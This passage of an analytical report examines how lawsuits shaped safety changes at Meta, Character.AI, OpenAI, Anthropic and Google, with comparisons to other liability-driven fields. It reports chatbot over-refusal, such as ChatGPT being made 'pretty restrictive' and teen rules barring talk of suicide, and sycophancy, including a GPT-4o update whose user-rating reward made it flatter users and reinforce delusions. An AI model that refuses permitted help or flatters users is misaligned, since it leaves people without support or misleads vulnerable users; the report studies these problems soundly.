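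| Kind of change | New Mexico order | Settlement with the states |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the product | Hidden like counts | Hidden like counts; no cosmetic surgery filters; the option of a feed without personalized recommendations; notifications off at night and during school |
| Access | A limit of 90 hours a month; stronger age checks | Two hours a day and no use from midnight to 6 a.m. unless a parent agrees; stronger age checks; removal of children under 13 |
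| Notices and oversight | Mandatory warnings; court supervision | No deceptive statements about safety; an independent auditor; faster answers to teenagers' reports |

Biedscheid also ordered restrictions on Meta's AI chatbots. His order did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or algorithmic recommendations, although these were the main targets of lawyers in these cases. According to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026), he thought restricting these features on Meta's platforms alone would harm the company, because the rest of the industry uses them too. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, called the omission disappointing because she considers those features very important in adolescents' problematic use. Meta has no deadline for the changes and has said it will appeal.

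The settlement addresses the problem of competitors by making part of Meta's payment depend on what they do. Calvert (2026) explains in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* that Meta will pay about $5.3bn more if Google and TikTok each contribute a similar sum and adopt three of the same changes: daily limits, night-time blocks and better age checks. All three restrict access, and none would improve the time teenagers do spend on the platform. The settlement's closest change to the recommendation system is a feed without personalization, which teenagers have to choose for themselves.

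Oregon's attorney general said in the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement* (2026) that Meta must "rebuild core parts" of its platforms. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, complained in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that the underlying harmful data practices would continue. EPIC's description is closer to the terms. Hiding like counts from minors and banning surgery filters do change the design, but most of the protection comes from limits on when and how long teenagers can use a product that otherwise works much as before.

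Money alone seems unlikely to push Meta further. Meta will pay up to $17bn over ten years, about $1.7bn a year, while Newsday (2026) reports that its 2025 revenue was $201bn. Its share price rose on the day of the settlement. Nobody knows yet whether the required changes will improve teenagers' mental health.

The platforms' recommendation systems are a fair comparison for a chatbot's dispositions because both come from training, both respond differently to each user, and plaintiffs blame both for keeping vulnerable people engaged. In New Mexico, the state won in court, but the judge did not order Meta to change its recommendations. A judge asked to order one developer to reduce its model's sycophancy may hear the same argument about fairness to that developer.

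### Why some fields improved and others withdrew

Three factors could explain the differences between these fields: whether outsiders can verify good care, how much providers lose by withdrawing, and whether withdrawing itself leads to lawsuits.

| Field | Main response | Can outsiders verify good care? | Is withdrawal cheap? | Does withdrawal lead to suits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital medicine | More tests, with little change in quality | Partly | No | Often |
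| Implant materials | Large suppliers left | Not by checking the material alone | Yes | No |
| Universities | Removal of some students, then revised policies | Poorly | Yes, for one student | Increasingly, under disability law |
| Websites after FOSTA | Closed sections and moves abroad | Poorly | Yes, for general sites | No |
| Social media | Time limits and age checks, with small design changes | Easily for limits, poorly for feeds | No | No |

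Of the possible explanations, how much an organization would lose by withdrawing fits these cases best. DuPont earned very little from implant materials and Craigslist earned nothing from personal ads, and both companies withdrew. Hospitals cannot stop treating heart patients. Meta accepted shorter hours for teenagers, who are its future adult users, but did not offer to close its platforms to them. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant loses little if the assistant avoids talking about despair. Companion apps cannot avoid the subject as easily because their users come for emotional conversation. If chatbot developers behave as these companies did, liability is more likely to produce over-refusal in general-purpose chatbots than in companion apps.

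The table cannot separate this explanation from the legal risk of withdrawing, because implant suppliers and websites could leave cheaply and without being sued for it. The university cases help a little. Removing one student was always cheap, but disability suits gradually made it legally risky, and several universities then rewrote their policies. This is some evidence that liability for withdrawal works, though slowly. Students were still suing Yale 17 years after Nott sued George Washington, and each change required a student willing to bring a case.

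Verification better explains who improved than who withdrew. Care appeared to improve when courts held doctors to a demanding standard that could be checked against hospital records. In anesthesiology, the profession could check whether a monitor was in use. In most of the 37 studies that Mello and colleagues reviewed, lawsuits put pressure on doctors without making clear what better care would be, and researchers found little improvement.

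Chatbots are easier to test than any of these professions. A developer or a court's expert can present a model with the same suicidal user a thousand times and count the good responses, which nobody can do with a doctor. If courts used such tests as the standard of care, that standard would be closer to the anesthesiologists' monitoring rules than to the one in an ordinary malpractice case. As with a conditional shield, the result would depend on which test the courts chose.

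Chatbots differ most from universities in the legal risk of withdrawing. Nott had a claim under disability law because his university had excluded him on account of an illness. A user whose chatbot cuts off every mention of depression might try a similar claim under the Americans with Disabilities Act, but federal courts disagree about whether the Act covers services that exist only online. The user has also lost only a conversation and may not know that a better one was possible, whereas Nott lost his room and his classes and had a letter from the university to prove it.

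## What Character.AI and OpenAI changed after they were sued

Character.AI has been a defendant since October 2024 and OpenAI since August 2025. Both companies announce most of their safety changes, so the order of events is fairly clear, but the dates alone cannot show that the suits caused the changes. Character.AI mostly added notices, then closed its main product to minors. OpenAI used all four kinds of response. It retrained its default model to handle distress better and built routers, alerts and age checks around it. For a time in 2025 it also made ChatGPT so restrictive that its chief executive acknowledged the drawbacks for ordinary users.

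### Character.AI's notices and its model for minors

On October 23, 2024, as Garcia's suit became public, Character.AI posted condolences on X with a link to a list of new safety features. The list did not mention the death, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. One feature was an external guardrail, a pop-up with a suicide hotline that would appear when a user typed certain words.

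Futurism reporters tested several suicide-themed chatbots on the site and found that the pop-up rarely appeared, even when they stated suicidal intent explicitly and urgently. Little had changed weeks later. The reporters chose which characters to test, so their results cannot establish a failure rate, but the tests show that a company can announce a safeguard that is largely missing from its product.

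Character.AI announced a larger set of changes on December 12, 2024, as a second lawsuit accused its chatbots of harming children. The main one was a separate model for teenage users, developed over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). Its stated goal was to "guide the model away from certain responses or interactions" and make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. This is the only measure in Character.AI's record that changed a model, and a model that avoids sexual and violent material can still fail to detect a teenager's growing despair.

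The other December measures gave people information. Inquirer lists a notification after an hour of use, which minors would have less freedom to change, and disclaimers reminding users that a character is not a real person and that its output is fiction. Parents would be able to see how long their child spent on the app and which characters the child liked best. Garcia had alleged that the characters often insisted they were real people. A disclaimer contradicts that claim but doesn't prevent a character from making it.

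### Closing open-ended chat to minors

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company explained that journalists and regulators had asked how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

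With those words, the company conceded that open-ended chat may harm teenagers even if the filters work perfectly. If so, neither better filters nor a model whose main improvement is avoiding certain content can solve the problem. The company could then either change how the characters relate to teenagers or stop offering them to teenagers, and it chose to stop.

The decision affected about 10 percent of Character.AI's 20 million users. That is a much greater loss than DuPont or Craigslist accepted when they withdrew, and it only partly fits the pattern from other fields. A company that sells emotional conversation cannot easily stop offering it altogether, but it can exclude the users who bring the greatest legal and political risk and keep the other 90 percent.

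To enforce the rule, Character.AI said it would combine its own methods of estimating age with tools from Persona, an identity-checking company. It also planned to found an independent nonprofit to work on safety in AI entertainment, according to The Record. The nonprofit fits none of the four kinds of response because founding it does not change the product.

Lawyers for the families doubted that the age limit was enough. Meetali Jain, of Tech Justice Law, told Bloomberg Law that the company had not explained what other entertainment it would offer minors, and that suits over children had shown only "the tip of the iceberg". Watwe, in *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, reported that Jain expected the next wave to concern adults. The announced changes for adults consist of a pop-up, a time notice and a disclaimer.

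Character.AI still has a separate experience for under-18s, according to a 2026 guide by eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The guide also describes "parental insights" tools and a page that lists mental health support and alternative creative activities for young people.

### What OpenAI wrote on the day of the Raine suit

OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. The post did not name them but referred to "recent heartbreaking cases." OpenAI wrote that it had planned to say more after its next major update but felt it should do so sooner.

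Much of the post describes safeguards that existed before the suit and so were not responses to it. OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and answer in supportive language, and had also trained them to refer suicidal users to 988 or a foreign equivalent. Classifiers blocked replies that went against this training, with stricter settings for minors and for people who had not logged in. ChatGPT also suggested breaks during very long sessions. Two months later OpenAI listed break reminders among its recent improvements, so its lists of new measures need checking against its older ones.

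The Raines' lawyers later quoted the post's admission about long conversations against OpenAI. As an example, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when somebody first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through replies they should have blocked.

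The two faults need different repairs. The first is that the model's safe behavior weakens as a conversation grows. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards in long conversations and studying how to make them hold from one conversation to the next. For the second, it was adjusting the thresholds at which its classifiers act. Changing thresholds is quicker, but lower ones will also block more harmless replies, and OpenAI did not say how many.

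The rest of the post described OpenAI's plans. The company wanted ChatGPT to calm people who were losing touch with reality. In its example, a user who has not slept for two nights says he can drive around the clock. The existing model might respond with curiosity and reinforce the idea, while the updated one would explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest. OpenAI also planned parental controls and was considering ways for users to reach emergency services, therapists or a trusted friend.

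### Routing and the new rules for teenagers

A week later, OpenAI set out its plans for the next 120 days in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and said the work was "already" under way. ChatGPT had recently gained a router that chose between a fast model and a slower "reasoning" model, which works through a problem before it answers. In the most important new measure, OpenAI would now route some conversations that showed acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected.

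OpenAI's router is an external guardrail, like Character.AI's pop-up, but the user still gets a conversation. The router moves the user to a model with different dispositions, so it can only be as good as that model.

On September 16, Altman (2025) announced stricter rules for minors in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. OpenAI would train ChatGPT not to flirt with them and not to discuss suicide or self-harm, "even in a creative writing setting". ChatGPT should still help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide. Altman wrote that the company put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers.

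Read literally, this rule requires over-refusal. A 16-year-old who wants to write a short story about a friend's suicide would get no help, and one who wants to talk about his own suicidal thoughts might get very little. The Under-18 Principles that OpenAI added to the Model Spec that December are less severe. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT should refuse immersive role-play about self-harm, but it should also "meet teens where they are", step in early when there is a credible risk and encourage them to involve parents or other trusted adults. The December version seems to require a conversation that Altman's version rules out. It is hard to tell from the documents which version describes ChatGPT's actual behavior.

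Altman also wrote that if a minor had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents, or the authorities if it could not reach the parents and harm was imminent. Three weeks earlier, the company had said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Miers and Yeh's objection to reporting users applies here too.

OpenAI published its plan for sorting users by age, *Building towards age prediction* (2025), on the same day. Software would estimate a user's age and apply the under-18 version when the estimate was uncertain. The rules for teenagers would therefore apply to some adults by mistake, though those adults could prove their age.

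OpenAI's *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish page for the launch, describes the parental controls that arrived on September 29. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off memory, voice or image generation. Linked accounts also get less graphic content and less sexual, romantic or violent role-play, unless the parent turns that protection off. If software detects that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, a small trained team reviews the case and alerts the parents when it finds signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise false alarms but preferred that to not alerting parents.

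The controls and alerts resemble two of the orders the Raines requested, but they work only if the parent and the teenager both agree to link accounts. The teenager can later unlink them, though OpenAI then notifies the parent. None of OpenAI's announcements describes the automatic termination that the Raines also requested.

### Complaints about routing

OpenAI began testing the new routing in September, and GPT-4o users noticed. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded to the "strong reactions" in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on September 28. He said that the system might switch models mid-chat, but only temporarily and one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

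The complaints are evidence of over-correction, but they are hard to interpret. OpenAI had first described routing for signs of acute distress, while Turley described it for "sensitive and emotional topics", which covers far more conversations. A user who was grieving for a parent but in no danger himself could have lost the model he had chosen and been told only if he asked. But many of the people who objected liked GPT-4o for its warmth, which the families' suits describe as part of the danger. OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, in August 2025, and restored it for paying users after protests. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some of them had become attached to a model known for pleasing people. An angry reaction from such a user could mean that the router had switched him unnecessarily or that it had worked as intended.

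### The retrained model and Altman's statement

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, the fast version of its default model, after training it to recognize distress more accurately, calm the conversation and point people to help while keeping a supportive tone. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had contributed. Some wrote ideal answers to difficult messages, and others rated replies from different models. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, used them to train and score the model, and reported large improvements in the scores.

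The update is the clearest example of the first kind of response in either company's record. OpenAI's sample replies suggest what it was aiming for. In one, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model tells him that no aircraft can do that, acknowledges that he is frightened and suggests ways to steady himself. It mentions the 988 hotline near the end, then invites him to keep talking by asking which part frightens him most.

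After the retraining, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 Instant handled sensitive conversations as well as the slower reasoning model, so it began routing them to Instant for quicker answers. On October 27 it said that it had also widened access to crisis hotlines and would test every future model for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. The testing may matter more in the long run, since it gives OpenAI a way to notice if a new model handles these conversations worse than the old one.

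Critics of the lawsuits are most likely to quote a post that Altman wrote on X on October 14, between the retraining and that explanation. *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (Axios, 2025) reports that he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He conceded that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems. He said OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate" the serious issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases.

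Few company leaders admit to over-refusal so directly, and Altman's statement is good evidence that OpenAI knowingly accepted some of it. But he did not say when the restrictions began, which requests ChatGPT had refused, or how many people they affected. Some of the restrictions may predate the Raine suit. Calling the old rules too strict also helped him justify the looser ones he was announcing, which included allowing erotica for verified adults.

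By his account, the company first became restrictive, as critics of the suits expect, and better tools then made the restrictions unnecessary, as supporters hope. The complaint that ChatGPT had become less enjoyable somewhat supports the argument that dissatisfied customers limit over-refusal, at least when the restrictions affect people who are not in crisis.

### What OpenAI loosened afterward

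OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's manner more than its safeguards. It made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and let users adjust the tone. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o and listed "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" among the faults it was still fixing. GPT-5.3 Instant followed on March 3 with fewer "unnecessary dead ends" and caveats, according to the release notes. Over-refusal therefore persisted for at least three months after Altman promised to relax the rules. But OpenAI was describing ChatGPT as a whole and did not say whether the needless refusals included people in distress.

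OpenAI did not go ahead with one planned loosening, its "adult mode." It delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company first wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment.

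OpenAI's March 16 update was more closely related to the lawsuits. It reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as replies that end by promising something the user will "never believe". Such phrasing is a small example of the persistent pull toward further conversation that the families' lawyers had complained about. OpenAI presented the change as a matter of tone.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, along with several other models. It said it did so because only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day, and because newer models offered the warmth and creative help that its admirers had wanted. In the announcement, OpenAI did not mention the lawsuits, most of which concern GPT-4o.

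ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that month, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), so even 0.1 percent could represent several hundred thousand people. Those who had chosen GPT-4o for its personality probably included some of the users most attached to it.

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, its users there moved to a model with different training, so they were no longer exposed to whatever tendency GPT-4o had to flatter. But OpenAI did not repair GPT-4o. *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, an OpenAI help page, confirms that the model remained available to software developers through the API, which lets other companies build on OpenAI's models. An outside company could therefore still offer GPT-4o in a companion app.

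In the same announcement, OpenAI retired GPT-5 Instant, four months after retraining it with the clinicians' help. By May the default was GPT-5.5 Instant, and in October GPT-6 began to replace GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT. A guardrail can stay in place when the model behind it changes, but OpenAI has to train each new model to respond well and test that it does.

### Age prediction, alerts and longer memory in 2026

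OpenAI launched its age-prediction system on ChatGPT's consumer plans on January 20, 2026 (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The system estimates age from signals such as the kinds of questions a person asks. The Raines had requested mandatory age verification, which is stricter. OpenAI still did not verify ages in August, according to Ortutay (2026, *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide*).

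In May OpenAI extended parental alerts to adults. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate one adult, who must accept within a week. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then decide, ideally within an hour, whether to send the contact a short message without any transcript. Like a crisis redirect, the feature directs the user to help outside the chatbot, but the contact already knows the user and may act even if the user does not, though it protects only adults who set it up in advance.

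A week later OpenAI returned to the weakness it had admitted in August 2025. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes two changes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT further to interpret an innocuous request differently if earlier messages contained signs of danger, which addresses the concern that harm builds up gradually. It also introduced "safety summaries", brief factual notes about serious warning signs that a separate model writes and ChatGPT sees in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time.

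The company also wanted the model to connect warning signs "without overreacting in ordinary conversations", and it tested whether the summaries made everyday replies worse. Users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The test covered ordinary chats, so it could not show whether the model would be too cautious with someone who was sad but safe.

OpenAI kept expanding its measures for minors. In July it began alerting parents when it banned a linked teenager's account for violent activity. Fiction, gaming and general anger do not trigger an alert. On August 18 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which applies automatically to anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the software estimates to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence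 or imply that it has feelings or consciousness. OpenAI also added break reminders for teenagers, cues that ChatGPT is an AI and alerts to parents about eating disorders. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the aim was to make the product safe "even if you don't use parental controls".

OpenAI's rules on feelings and romance concern how the model relates to a teenager. Character.AI did not address this when it closed its chats to minors. Adults do not get the same protection by default, although the Model Spec has discouraged isolation and emotional reliance for everyone since October 2025.

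Safety routing has also lasted. On September 14, 2026, OpenAI stopped automatically switching paying users from fast models to reasoning models, but according to its *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes". In the same months, OpenAI limited some new features, including one that connects medical records, to adults, but it did not link those limits to distress.

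### Counting the measures

The table lists the changes that the two companies announced after each was first sued. A measure and its later extensions are one entry, as with the three revisions of the Model Spec. The table excludes both general changes to ChatGPT's tone and safeguards that existed before the first suit.

| Date | Company | Measure | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | Character.AI | Hotline pop-up for certain words | Guardrail |
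| Dec. 2024 | Character.AI | Separate model for minors | Model |
| Dec. 2024 | Character.AI | Notification after an hour | Notice |
| Dec. 2024 | Character.AI | Disclaimers that characters are not real | Notice |
| Dec. 2024 | Character.AI | Information for parents about use | Notice |
| Nov. 2025 | Character.AI | End of open-ended chat for minors, with age checks | Access |
| Sept. 2025 | OpenAI | Routing of sensitive messages | Guardrail |
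| Sept. 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls | Access |
| Sept. 2025 | OpenAI | Alerts to parents, widened in 2026 | Guardrail |
| Oct. 2025 | OpenAI | Retraining of the default model with clinicians | Model |
| Oct. 2025 | OpenAI | Wider access to crisis hotlines | Notice |
| Oct. 2025 | OpenAI | Revised Model Spec, updated twice since | Paperwork |
| Jan. 2026 | OpenAI | Age prediction | Access |
| Feb. 2026 | OpenAI | Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Model |
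| May 2026 | OpenAI | Trusted Contact | Guardrail |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Training on warning signs in context | Model |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Safety summaries | Guardrail |
| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI | Teen rules on suicide, romance and feelings | Model |
| Aug. 2026 | OpenAI | Teen break reminders and AI cues | Notice |

Of the 19 measures, five changed the model that users talk to, five added software around it, three restricted access, and six were notices or paperwork. OpenAI made four of the five model changes. Character.AI made the other one, for minors, and less than a year later stopped offering them the open-ended chat that the model was for.

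Only two of the five changes, the retraining of October 2025 and the training of May 2026, clearly aimed at deeper alignment. Character.AI's model for minors steered away from certain content, removing GPT-4o replaced one set of dispositions with another, and the teen rules combine sensible limits on intimacy with a possible ban on talking about suicide. The classification of the teen rules is also doubtful. Altman wrote in 2025 that OpenAI would train ChatGPT to follow such rules, but the 2026 announcement refers to both "model protections and product interventions", so filters may enforce some of them.

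Counting every measure equally understates the retraining. A change to the default model reaches everyone who uses it, while Trusted Contact reaches only adults who enroll and parental controls reach only families who link accounts. By number of conversations affected, model changes were probably a much larger part of OpenAI's response than four of 13 entries would suggest.

The public record is also incomplete, however the changes are counted. OpenAI promised in August 2025 to adjust its classifiers' thresholds but gave no dates or values. Those adjustments could affect how often ChatGPT blocks a reply more than any new feature would. OpenAI's product release notes omit the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing changed. Character.AI may have altered its adult model without announcing it.

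The announcements also do not report how many messages the router diverted, how many parents received false alarms, or how often ChatGPT declined a safe question about grief before and after each change. These figures would settle the dispute about over-refusal, and OpenAI and Character.AI could compile them from their own logs. Outsiders have to test the models themselves to learn how they respond to a person in distress.

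## Whether the lawsuits caused those changes

Nearly all the changes at Character.AI and OpenAI came after a lawsuit, but many also came after a press investigation, a letter from state attorneys general or a new bill. Measuring the suits' effect would require knowing what the companies would have done without them. Comparing sued developers with the others would not give a fair estimate, because most suits target the most popular chatbots, which also attract the most reporters and regulators. The available evidence is limited to the order of events, a rough comparison with developers that no family had sued, and statements by people with an interest in the answer.

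### The other pressures

| Date | Event | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies and Google | Lawsuit |
| Apr. 2025 | OpenAI withdraws a flattering GPT-4o update | Users |
| June 2025 | The New York Times reports on ChatGPT and delusions | Press |
| Aug. 14, 2025 | Reuters reveals Meta's chatbot rules | Press |
| Aug. 25, 2025 | 44 attorneys general write to AI companies about children | State officials |
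| Aug. 26, 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Lawsuit |
| Sept. 5, 2025 | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI | State officials |
| Sept. 11, 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opens its chatbot inquiry | Federal regulator |
| Oct. 2025 | California enacts SB 243; two senators propose banning companion chatbots for minors | Legislators |
| Nov. 6, 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | Lawsuits |

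The press reported on chatbot-related delusions before the courts addressed them. The Times article, which Longreads (2025) summarized, described ChatGPT reinforcing delusional thinking, in one case in a man with no history of mental illness. In August, Horwitz (2025) revealed in *Meta let chatbots engage in inappropriate conversations with minors, Reuters reports* that Meta's internal rules had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. The 44 attorneys general cited that reporting when they wrote to the industry, a day before the Raines sued.

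The FTC sent its orders to seven companies, including both defendants as well as Meta, Google's parent and Snap, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025). It used a power to study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders threatened no immediate penalty. But the FTC asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, which is close to the families' complaint.

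Some of this pressure came from the lawsuits. The California and Delaware letter mentioned the death of a young Californian who had talked with ChatGPT at length, and OpenAI had to take both officials seriously because they were reviewing its corporate restructuring. The Raines' law firm, Edelson (2026), writes that it has advised the California governor's office, the state's attorney general and federal lawmakers on AI safety legislation. The firm is advertising for clients and benefits from claiming influence, but its account suggests that a lawsuit can also affect a company through regulators or legislation. If these indirect effects count, the lawsuits contributed more to the changes than the dates of court filings suggest.

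### OpenAI's work before the Raine suit

OpenAI's best evidence that it would have acted without the lawsuits is the update it released on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to reward agreement, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and the users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it.

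Users soon complained, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let faults in a model's behavior block a launch. It also acknowledged that many people now used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice and said such use would become a larger part of its safety work. All of this happened almost four months before the Raines sued.

However, the withdrawal did less than OpenAI's account implies. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Altman's post had described the last couple of updates as too flattering. Adam Raine died on April 11, so he never used the update that OpenAI withdrew, and he probably spent his last two weeks talking with the version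 it brought back. A profile of the family's lawyer on Edelson's site places the reversal less than three weeks after Raine's death. Neither OpenAI nor the Times links the two events.

Other work on users' distress also began before the suit. In March 2025 Altman forwarded puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. By June, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was presenting his team's work on vulnerable users to colleagues. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in early August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions.

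OpenAI had done much less to find users in danger. That spring its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for suicidal users. This fits the family's allegation that software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages but OpenAI did not act on them. By November 2025 the company was searching for conversations about self-harm and alerting parents.

Competition pushed OpenAI in the other direction. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI was already defending the Raine suit.

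### Developers that no family had sued

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, provides the clearest comparison. As of August 2026, Morgan & Morgan's *Claude Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026), a page on which the plaintiffs' firm seeks clients, mentions no widely reported suit blaming Claude for a child's suicide. Anthropic began testing for sycophancy in 2022, two years before Garcia sued. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published two weeks before the Raine suit, describes Anthropic's work with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organization. Anthropic passed what it learned to its training team so that Claude would handle conversations about self-harm with more nuance instead of refusing them.

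Anthropic's largest reported gains came afterward. In December 2025 it wrote that Claude Opus 4.1, released three weeks before the Raine suit, had responded appropriately in 56 percent of multi-turn test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, while Opus 4.5, released that November, did so in 86 percent. Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075 percent of harmless single requests on the subject. Anthropic ran these tests without the standing instructions that Claude normally receives, so they come closer to measuring the model's dispositions.

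No family had sued Anthropic, yet by its own measurements it improved its model without much over-refusal. Anthropic wrote and graded the tests, and it had a commercial reason to look careful while its competitors were in court. It also reported that when researchers gave its models older conversations that might already have turned sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10 percent of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37 percent of the time because Anthropic had trained it to push back more, sometimes more than users liked. Anthropic had reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5.

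Anthropic also took measures similar to those of the companies that were sued. It requires users to be at least 18, and a classifier triggers a banner with helpline numbers. Its published protocol on suicide and self-harm has no date, but it links to the December post and covers much of what SB 243 requires, including crisis referrals. The statute is the most likely explanation for the protocol. In a 2026 assessment, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, praised Claude's crisis resources but advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support, because it often misjudged whether to inform, listen or refer.

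Meta responded very differently. On August 29, 2025, three days after the Raines sued OpenAI, it said it would train its AI to avoid flirting with minors and discussing self-harm or suicide with them (Singh, 2025, *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*). It would also temporarily limit the characters they could talk to. Meta was responding to pressure on itself from the Reuters investigation, a Senate inquiry and a report released the day before by Common Sense Media (2025), which found that its chatbots encouraged discussions of self-harm. According to PC Gamer, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the models would learn "not to engage with teens on these topics" and would guide them to expert resources.

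Critics of the lawsuits predict this response, but bad publicity was apparently enough to make Meta adopt it without a prominent suit over a chatbot user's death. In October, two Meta executives, Mosseri and Wang (2025), described a softer rule in the post *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*. Meta's characters would avoid "age-inappropriate" discussions of suicide but respond safely when a teenager raised the subject. Mosseri and Wang also announced that parents would be able to block characters or turn off one-on-one chats with them.

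In January 2026 Meta went further and paused teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. Fortune (2026) noted that the pause came days before the New Mexico trial over child exploitation on Meta's platforms. That lawsuit may have influenced the timing, but it was a state's suit about a different harm. The pause also affected only a side product, since teenagers kept access to Meta's general assistant.

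Google is a less useful comparison because it was a defendant in *Garcia* from the start. Semafor's *A new lawsuit claims Gemini assisted in suicide* reports that Google had already agreed to settle that case when the first death suit over Gemini was filed in March 2026. In the new suit, Joel Gavalas alleges that Gemini drew his 36-year-old son Jonathan into a delusional world before Jonathan died by suicide. Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says the company had built safeguards with medical professionals but AI models "are not perfect". Google also said Gemini had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times, as OpenAI had said ChatGPT did with Adam Raine.

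Five weeks later, in *An update on our mental health work*, Google executives Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) announced changes to Gemini, including a one-touch link to crisis hotlines that stays available for the rest of a conversation. They also said Google had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, but did not say when. The Gavalas family complains of something close to such reinforcement. The executives said the protections that keep Gemini from acting as a companion to minors already existed, but again gave no dates.

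Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* noted that Google's announcement did not mention the lawsuit. Google also pledged $30m to crisis hotlines over three years and, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026), said the gift was unrelated to the case. The timing suggests that the suit hastened the new hotline interface, though Google could have planned the interface before the suit.

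### What the comparison suggests

Developers that no family had sued over their own chatbots used all four kinds of response. Anthropic retrained its models, added a banner, limited access to adults and published a protocol. Meta trained its models to avoid the subject, then blocked teenagers from using its characters. Whether a company has been sued therefore doesn't explain its choice of response well. The kind of product seems to matter more, since Anthropic sells a general assistant to adults and Meta's characters were a minor part of its business.

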